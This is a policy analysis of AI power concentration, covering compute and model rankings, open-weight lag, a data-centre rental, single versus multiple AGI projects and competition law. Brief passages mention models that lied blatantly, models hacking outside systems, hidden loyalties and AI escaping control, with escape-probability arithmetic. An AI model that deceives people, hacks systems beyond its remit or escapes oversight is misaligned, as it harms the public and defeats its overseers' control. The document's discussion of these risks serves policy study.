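Another question avoids part of this problem, because all the experts could choose from all 24 risks. They picked the three that worried them most for the next five years, and 23.5% included centralised power, almost twice the 12.5% (3 ÷ 24) expected from random choices. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

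## Do the largest data centres secure a lasting lead?

Most routes to power that Forethought describes require one group to have much stronger AI than everyone else for long enough to use it. In late 2026 no developer had such a lead in public models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within four points of one another on a leading index, although OpenAI had probably begun the year with almost 50% more compute than Anthropic. The best open-weight models trailed by roughly four to seven months. Large data centres gave developers a more lasting advantage in how much work they could do, because even a free model needs chips to run.

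### Does compute predict the best model?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. The table compares developers' scores in November 2026 with Epoch AI's estimates of the compute they used in December 2025. Google's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's is calculated from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above a model that had scored 57. The other two scores come from Artificial Analysis' November results for Claude Fable 5.2 and Meta's Muse models.

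| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Model | Score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Muse Wonder | 44 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Grok | Not in the top six in October |

Meta also has a stronger model, Muse Wonder Full. It seems to have scored no more than 50 in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked a Google model sixth with that score.

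The three developers with the most compute took the first three places. If compute had nothing to do with the ranking, this would happen one time in ten. But Anthropic had the least compute of the three and came first. A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, where d is the difference between a developer's places in the two orders and n is the number of developers:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

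Identical orders give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Anthropic rises two places, OpenAI and Google each fall one, and the other two stay where they are if SpaceXAI comes last:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (2² + 1² + 1²) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.7

Random orders agree at least this well 12% of the time, so five developers are too few to establish a relationship. The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the order. It would rise to 0.9 if OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places, and some tests put OpenAI first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2 on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. The order can also differ within one index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave an earlier OpenAI model 166 points overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Anthropic led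 by three points in software engineering.

The compute estimates have wide margins of error, and they include the chips that serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, while research took about 60% of Anthropic's spending on compute. If the same shares held for the chips they had in December, their research compute was:

OpenAI: 50% × 1.74 million ≈ 870,000

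Anthropic: 60% × 1.19 million ≈ 710,000

On this measure, OpenAI's advantage shrinks from 46% to a little over 20%. It probably shrank further during 2026. Anthropic reportedly doubled its compute spending between the first and second quarters, and Epoch AI cites forecasts that both companies would have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. Anthropic may therefore have trained its November model with nearly as much compute as OpenAI had. The comparison also can't show how much Stargate will help OpenAI, because most Stargate campuses are not running yet.

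Developers can also raise a score by letting a model work for longer on each question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found OpenAI and Anthropic tied at 53 points, but OpenAI's model cost $3.26 per task and Anthropic's $7.63. Two developers with equal scores can therefore get very different amounts of work from the same chips.

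Meta is the clearest case of a developer whose compute did not bring a leading model. By the median estimates, it had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic, but it scored 21 points lower on the current index. One likely reason is that Meta made frontier AI its priority only in late 2025, by Epoch AI's account. The size of the gap depends on the test. In September, Meta was five points behind the leaders on the previous version of the index, according to results reproduced in the newsletter The Code. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored higher than any other model on a test of reading professional documents.

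The leading developer has changed quickly. Anthropic led when Artificial Analysis launched its current index on 27 October. Google took the lead the next day, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported, and Anthropic had regained it by 17 November. Compute probably helps determine which developers can compete at the frontier, but it is a poor guide to which of them leads in a given month. Part of the link between compute and competitiveness may exist because developers with better models attract the money to rent more chips.

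### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

To express a lag in months, researchers look for the first closed model that did as well as a newer open-weight one:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − date when a closed model first reached its score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this method to Artificial Analysis' index and found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates from different tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produced another for cybersecurity, which appeared in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

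| What the test covers | Who made the estimate | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis' index, GLM-5.2 only | yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

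The later estimates are larger, but they do not show that the lag is growing, because the tests differ. Epoch AI's general estimate was about three months in October 2025 and has risen only slightly since. Epoch AI compares the May 2026 gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so China's lag is similar. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

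Artificial Analysis measures the gap in points, and the gap grew sharply when the company changed its tests. On the old version of its index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. On the new version, the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

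One explanation is that developers had tuned open-weight models to familiar public tests. In the new version, 60% of the index depends on private questions or answers, which are harder to train for. But Artificial Analysis also added difficult scientific work, where the open-weight models did especially badly, so the jump may reflect the change in subject matter. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line.

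The Republican chairs of two US House committees think Chinese models' lag has become dangerously short in cybersecurity. In a November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind. Their evidence is an unnamed American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model was about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. Epoch AI estimated in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, so the two assessments differ by only a month or two.

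What a trailing model can already do matters more than the exact number. In an Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### How followers catch up

Developers that are behind can avoid much of the trial and error by using published methods. Many Chinese developers describe their techniques when they release a model, so each can build on the others' work. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that this openness keeps China near the frontier "despite significant compute constraints", according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

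Followers can also distil stronger models by training their own on those models' answers. In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The House chairs also say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the answers.

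How long a lead can last depends partly on which of these two methods matters more. A developer can prevent distillation by not releasing its best model, but stopping ideas from spreading is harder because researchers publish and change jobs. The chairs attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation, while the commission emphasises open research. Both probably contribute, and the available estimates of the lag do not separate their effects.

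More efficient algorithms help followers run models as well as train them. A chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced shows DeepSeek's V4 Flash scoring 50 on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' index at about $0.03 per task. The models that scored higher cost between $0.40 and $3 per task. A customer with a million tasks would pay about $30,000 for V4 Flash and at least $400,000 for a higher-scoring model, and may prefer the saving to slightly better answers.

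Finally, a follower can rent chips. A US House investigation found that Chinese developers use chips remotely as well as smuggling them, according to MLex's *US House committee warns China maintains pathways to procure AI chips* (2026). Renting mainly helps developers that have money but cannot import hardware, and the chips' owner can end the arrangement.

### Chinese models in American companies

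The House chairs spent seven months examining how American businesses use Chinese open-weight models. They found that companies of all sizes were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as the report's main examples.

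Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports these details and says that neither company had paid the Chinese developers. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how many companies use such models.

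The chairs compare this with American networks' use of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They note that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also warn that the models could behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

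The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. A developer cannot remotely switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded, although it could withhold the next version. DoorDash thought that one model might take six months to replace because it was embedded in a larger system, but that most of the others would be easier to replace. Three companies are too few to show how common either situation is.

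*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the inquiry politically motivated and expect it to raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times has an obvious interest in criticising the inquiry, but the point about cost is consistent with the chairs' finding that American developers offer no open-weight model with the same combination of price and performance.

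Companies that can run a free model depend less on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they may not need the best model to summarise a support call. But they come to depend on Chinese developers for improvements, and the chairs say that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help those developers bear heavy losses.

### Why SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to a competitor

In early 2026 Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, and they ran into limits on how much they could use Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage were growing at an 80-fold annual rate when the company had planned for 10-fold, and that this had caused "difficulties with compute". Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that in May SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW of power.

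Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic was using. Anthropic also got part of Colossus 2, and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the price may have included a large premium.

SpaceX had several reasons to rent out the site. Elon Musk said that his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also cites the site's mix of chip types. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so fast ones often wait for slow ones. The work of answering customers' requests is easier to divide, because each group of chips can handle separate requests. The rent would also give SpaceX more revenue to show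 investors before it went public.

The deal made sense for both companies because Anthropic could earn more from the chips than SpaceX could. Suppose, using invented numbers, that SpaceX could earn $2 an hour from a chip by running Grok, while Anthropic could earn $6 by running Claude. Any rent between $2 and $6 would leave both better off. An owner without a leading model can therefore still make a good return by renting out its chips, but this helps a competitor win customers and pay for better models.

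Musk said that SpaceX could take back the chips it rents to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX has not given up on its own models. In May it was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what SpaceXAI had used at the end of 2025. The rental shows that a large data centre did not by itself give SpaceX a leading model, but SpaceX can take back its chips when the contract ends and try again.

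### When a lag of a few months matters

A short lag can still be a large difference in ability if progress is fast. On Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that average pace, a lag of seven months is worth:

7 × (80 − 28) ÷ 10 ≈ 36 percentage points

If AI systems made research faster, a lead of the same number of months would represent more progress, but followers might speed up too. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leader's research becomes three times as fast. If the follower still needs six months to copy each advance, it will be behind by as much progress as takes 18 months today. If its copying also becomes three times as fast, the lag falls to two months and the difference in ability stays as it is today.

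Estimates based on public models also leave out the time before release. If a leader uses a model internally for five months before publishing it, and a follower publishes its own after one month, a measured lag of four months is really eight:

4 + (5 − 1) = 8 months

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones, and keeping those models internal prevents competitors from distilling them. A close ranking of public models is therefore good evidence that customers have a choice, but much weaker evidence that no company has a large lead.

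### Having a model and running it at scale

Free weights still require expensive hardware. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. If each parameter takes one byte, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so merely loading the model takes 35 of them:

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35

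Storing the numbers more compactly could halve this, but the chips also need memory for the work itself.

Suppose a university and a large AI company download the same model. Every 40 chips can run 100 copies at once. The university has 400 chips, and the company sets aside 400,000. Both want to check a million computer programs for security flaws, and one copy takes a day to check each program.

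| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 400 | 400,000 |
| Copies running at once | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Time to check a million programs | 1,000 days | 1 day |

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a university has the same model as a company but would need almost three years to do what the company does in a day. By then, the company could have repaired or exploited every flaw it found. The university would gain far more from extra chips than from a model a few months newer.

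Extra copies help less when some steps have to wait for others. If a share s of a project must happen in sequence and n copies divide the rest, then:

speed compared with one copy = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If a tenth of the project must happen in sequence, the university's 1,000 copies finish it 9.9 times as fast as one copy would, and the company's million copies finish it 10 times as fast. A thousandfold advantage in chips then makes the company only about 1% faster. AI research lies between these two cases. Researchers can run many experiments side by side, but they often need the results of one to design the next. A company with more compute can also run larger experiments, which many small ones cannot always replace.

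## Would one government-led project be safer than several private ones?

A single government-led project could end the race between American developers and might be easier to pause, but it would remove the competitors that now limit one another's power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the most detailed comparison, concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but warns against being confident either way. In September 2026 the US government chose to leave development to several companies and let them regulate themselves.

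Davidson and Hadshar's comparison concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all the work people do. They use "centralising" to mean merging the American developers, or closing all but the leader, so that only one project does pre-training. Strict licensing of several developers does not count as centralising, although one critic replied that a regulator who decides who may train what is effectively a central authority.

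They don't think centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily a single one. Governments can also get involved through contracts and partnerships, as they do with weapons makers.

### Racing between developers

A developer with no American competitors would lose less by delaying a model to test it. However, a government could also slow a race between several companies by regulating them, and teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition can also help safety, because competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish research that makes them look responsible, and because customers may prefer AI they can trust.

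The hope about customers has weakened since 2024. In a later discussion of the comparison, a critic pointed out that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and many people, including the critic, used them anyway because they were more capable. A reply that appears to be Davidson's accepted this but doubted that a typical government project would do much better. Companies have also ignored their own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The case for centralising is therefore strongest if governments prove unable to regulate several developers.

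### More projects, more chances of disaster

Another critic argued that every additional project is a further chance of building a dangerous system, even if nobody races. If each of n projects has a 5% chance of producing AI that escapes control, and the chances are independent, then:

chance of at least one escape = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 5% for one project, 14% for three and 23% for five. The critic doubted that a safe system built a few months earlier would offer much protection, because killing or threatening people is easier than defending them.

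Davidson replied that one responsible project might save the rest. It could find a reliable way to control AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous. If each project has a 40% chance of finding a reliable control method, a single project has a 60% chance of failing, while five independent projects have only an 8% chance of all failing (0.6⁵). But there is also a 99% chance that at least one of the five fails (1 − 0.4⁵).

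Which side the arithmetic supports depends on whether one well-controlled system can protect people from an uncontrolled one. Davidson expected that it could for the next few years, but thought it might not once AI could design weapons that could end the world. The critic thought companies were unlikely to give such a valuable discovery to competitors. Real projects also share methods and staff, so they would succeed or fail together more often than these figures suggest.

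### Racing between countries

If the United States pooled its compute, it might get far enough ahead of China to slow down later without losing its lead. However, the gain from merging the developers might be modest, because much of the pooled compute would still have to serve customers.

China might respond by centralising too, by trying harder to steal American models, or even by blockading Taiwan. Lawfare adds that a race to build data centres and power plants would suit China, which is good at very large construction projects. A project founded to beat China would also be politically hard to pause.

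A government could instead centralise AI development to make it safer, which might alarm China less. Davidson and Hadshar thought this motive much less likely, and official language in 2026 supports their view. The US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that "America is in a race" and that the country intends to win. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also describes a contest between democracies and authoritarian states.

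Some respondents saw a stronger case for one project that included both the United States and China. The US government can regulate a race between American companies, but nobody can regulate both countries. However, either government could use what it learned from the joint project in a secret one at home.

### Security against theft

One project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from government security experts. Several projects are only as secure as the weakest, if they all have similar models. A critic illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's weights. Against three projects they have to divide their effort, so their chance falls to 33% for each:

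1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

Three projects would be as secure as one only if the chance for each fell to about 21%.

However, a single project would be a more tempting target, and it could have more staff than the companies it replaced. In Davidson and Hadshar's example, three companies with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000, any of whom might leak secrets. They expected centralising to help more against thieves in general than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try. The security benefit of centralising depends largely on whether the government can protect several developers at once. One of the two researchers thought it could give two to five projects very strong security.

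### Speed and management

More compute could make a single project faster, but bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could make it slower. One respondent compared AI with nuclear fusion, where many groups tried different machines in the 1960s before most funding went to one design, the tokamak, and argued that this centralisation held the field back for decades. Another attributed the delay to poor magnets, materials and electronics, in which case researchers may have centralised because fusion was hard. The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison for speed, because almost no work on the bomb had been done before it began, while AI companies already spend enormous sums.

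Some critics see the inefficiency of a government project as an advantage, because they want AI development to go more slowly so that researchers have longer to learn how to control it. Davidson and Hadshar considered this reasonable but did not favour bureaucracy that also made safety work less competent. A deliberate pause would be more useful, and a single project is easier to pause because fewer people have to agree. A government that closely supervised several companies might be able to pause them too.

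How fast and how safely a project works also depends on thousands of decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to test the results. Suppose, for illustration, that the quality of each project's management is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A single project would average 50, while the best of five would average 83 and the worst 17. A group of several projects would therefore probably include one that is run better than a single project would be, and one that is run worse.

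How well a government project was run would also depend on who was in office. One commenter stopped weighing the benefits of a US-led project because they expected President Trump to appoint someone who would neither understand nor care about the dangers.

### Concentration of power

The democratic argument for a government project is that companies were never meant to hold political power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that a private developer's AGI might obey its chief executive, who could outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the company's largest shareholders would hold power that in a democracy belongs to voters. The note also predicts that a government would take over a private project that came close to AGI, probably in haste.

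But a company's government can watch it and seize it if necessary. A national project would have no such overseer at home. Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons to expect one project to concentrate power:

- It would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, such as a hidden loyalty in its models.
- It would have less reason to sell its best models, so the public would have weaker AI.
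- It would work more closely with the government, because a president can deal with one project more easily than with five.

Several competing companies have to offer good products to survive. The law could require a single project to sell access, publish its risk assessments and stay out of politics, but a government could repeal these rules. Davidson and Hadshar had also seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

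This is why they judged centralisation "probably net bad". They said they could be wrong if governments fail to regulate or protect several developers, if China is unable to speed up, or if somebody designs a single project with strong enough safeguards. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes control below 10%. A reader who thinks it much higher could reasonably prefer one careful project despite the danger of dictatorship. In the later comment, the writer, apparently Davidson, was more worried about racing than before but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and two better than six.

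### One project for training, many companies for sales

A reply to Davidson and Hadshar proposed a "Pre-Training Project" that would train base models, test them for catastrophic risks and do almost nothing else. More than five companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them. The project could not charge customers monopoly prices or use its AI for lobbying. No other Western developer could increase the compute used in pre-training, which would end that part of the race.

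The design has three weaknesses. The project may turn its base models into agents for AI research, so its staff would still have the strongest systems before anyone else. It could withhold a new model from a company that displeased its leaders, unless the law guaranteed equal access. Companies might also continue to race in post-training.

Another reply mentioned computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a coalition that would develop several AGIs at the same pace, each on its own computers. The coalition would coordinate the race without giving one project sole control of the technology.

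### An international project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the new organisation's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations, and the organisation would hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

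The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that follow the rules, with half divided equally and half by population. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the developer, releasing a model or limiting whom the AI may obey, would need two-thirds.

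That threshold may not restrain the United States for long. If only voting shares count, then:

US share of votes = 52 ÷ (100 − percentage of shares without votes)

The United States would hold two-thirds of the votes on its own once 22% of the shares had no vote, which could happen if companies bought nearly all of the 23%. A summary of the proposal adds a rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree to major decisions, so the United States would also need the support of five of the other eight founders. The draft treaty leaves this rule out, although it would be the allies' main protection.

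The founders would also have physical safeguards. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and the founders' leaders would all have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them, though this would leave the American-owned chips running.

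Non-member countries that followed the project's rules would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. This is partly to give them less reason to steal the model weights or attack the data centres. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

Forethought wants fixed voting shares because a country might otherwise gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary. A permanent one, which people could design with AI's help, would be due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first. But if the project had by then become the de facto world government that Forethought fears, its leaders might refuse to renegotiate.

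The proposal's author tentatively preferred an international project to the feasible alternatives, but has since become more hesitant. The author now expects a weaker intelligence explosion and thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to produce AI that people can control.

The arrangements differ in who could stop them.

| Arrangement | Who could remove its leader? | Who could refuse it compute? |
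|---|---|---|
| Several private developers | Each company's board or controlling shareholders | Cloud and chip suppliers, within their contracts, and governments through permits |
| One US government project | The president, unless Congress gave the power to someone else | Congress through the budget, and foreign chip suppliers |
| Pre-Training Project | Not specified | Whoever owned its data centres |
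| International project | Apparently the United States alone, because this is not listed as a major decision | Founders with kill switches, and countries that supply chips |

A national project has the weakest protection against misuse by a president, because the president could dismiss a director who refused to help. The international project would at least give foreign governments a way to interfere. For example, the Netherlands could stop the export of ASML's machines. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could invest but would not be a founder.

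### Where governments and developers stood in 2026

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Basu says the one-page document sets out four kinds of checks on the companies, including outside reviews and supervision by an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding", and it refers only vaguely to future laws. His adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

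The administration has also brought some AI work closer to the state without merging the developers. Its Genesis Mission joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and national laboratories to use AI in science. Carter (2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*) reports that in October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

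Public ownership could also centralise control. Tom's Hardware reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would hold 50% of the voting shares in American AI companies, and that Trump was exploring a public stake. Under Sanders's plan the companies would remain separate, but the same shareholder would hold half the votes in each.

Altman has come closest to endorsing a government project. Early in 2026 he said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but he did not think this likely and stressed partnership instead (Cassel, *Sam Altman wonders*). Amodei is uneasy about private companies building AI but prefers joint governance to sole government control (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has called for a standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google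 DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Essays from DeepMind's new institute propose independent tests and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown (24matins, 2026, *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI*).

Opinion is more divided outside the companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants full public ownership (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026). Khanna discusses two economists' case for nationalising parts of the industry but would rather have the state act as a referee (*Who should own AI?*, 2026). The R Street Institute opposes government control altogether (*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

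In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects to letting a few companies decide who may work at the frontier, and proposes a well-funded research commons that could compete with them. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement could limit several developers at once without creating a single project that someone could capture.

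## What could limit the concentration, and what has been tried?

Competition authorities have done the most to limit concentration in AI, but they have focused on ordinary cloud services and have not blocked any of the large partnerships between cloud companies and developers. Public computing programmes give researchers access to chips, though each is much smaller than Stargate's campus in Abilene. A few laws and company policies now cover what developers do with their strongest models. Local authorities can delay a data centre or change its terms, but they have no authority over the AI that runs there.

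Marciniak argues that a provider threatens people's rights most when they need its service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. Competition law deals mainly with how easily people can replace a provider, so Marciniak considers it necessary but not sufficient.

### Review of partnerships and mergers

Competition authorities can block a merger before it happens, but few important AI deals have been ordinary mergers. A cloud company can gain influence over a developer without gaining control by buying a minority stake and signing a supply contract, and EU merger review applies only to changes of control.

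In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to answer questions about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The publicly reported investments came to $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. FTC staff found in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the developers had to spend a large part of this money on their investors' clouds. Some investors also had exclusive rights or a right to be consulted. They could see confidential information about the developers' models, finances and customers while building competing models. The staff worried that other developers might find it harder to get compute and that the partners might find it harder to leave, but they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

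Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented. Ferguson stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). He became the agency's chair three days later. That August, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the study's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

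The FTC has since been investigating whether Microsoft illegally monopolises much of the market for business computing with its own cloud software and AI, including its Copilot assistant. By February 2026 the agency had sent legal demands for information to at least six of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). A separate FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies concerns dangers to consumers, not competition (Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026)).

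Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review deals that give an investor "material influence", which is easier to show than control. It thought Microsoft had gained such influence over OpenAI in 2019, and investigated whether Microsoft had since gained control. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had not, and closed the case. It had already closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's staff as a merger, but allowed the deal.

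A ban on such partnerships could have backfired, because OpenAI and Anthropic needed the money to compete with Google. Authorities could instead allow the investment but forbid exclusive rights, or stop the investor's model developers from seeing its partner's plans. They would have to act quickly, since OpenAI ended its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft by renegotiating before any authority had ruled against it. The three investments the FTC studied total $24.3 billion, less than two-fifths of what Anthropic raised in a single round in May 2026.

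### Rules on switching clouds

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra duties on the most important digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to be named. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives three reasons: they are the two largest cloud services in the EU, they have led the market for nearly two decades, and their proprietary features make it hard for businesses to leave. Large investments in AI strengthen their position.

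The companies have six months to comply. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that they must make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between the software services offered on their clouds. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Amazon would be about $70 billion. The first fines under the law, in 2025, were far smaller, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

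Neither cloud service reaches the law's numerical thresholds, so the Commission had to rely on a broader judgement of their importance. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, objects in *Clouded Judgment* that the Commission confused being a gatekeeper with being large in its preliminary findings. The Commission's point about switching partly answers this, since it concerns customers' dependence rather than the providers' size. Amazon plans to challenge the decision, according to Faisal's *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (2026), so a court may have to decide.

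Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google Cloud. This omission matters more for AI than for other computing, because Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute, while Microsoft and Amazon together own about 30%. The Commission also left out Oracle, which owns or will own the chips at five of the seven Stargate sites, so the decision does not affect OpenAI's contracts there.

Britain has relied on voluntary changes. In July 2025 an inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended investigating AWS and Microsoft for "strategic market status", which would let the authority impose binding rules on their cloud services. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided against this for the time being and accepted non-binding commitments on egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud) and on making different clouds work together. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud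 practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* quotes the head of Civo, a smaller British provider, who expected voluntary arrangements to have no "real impact".

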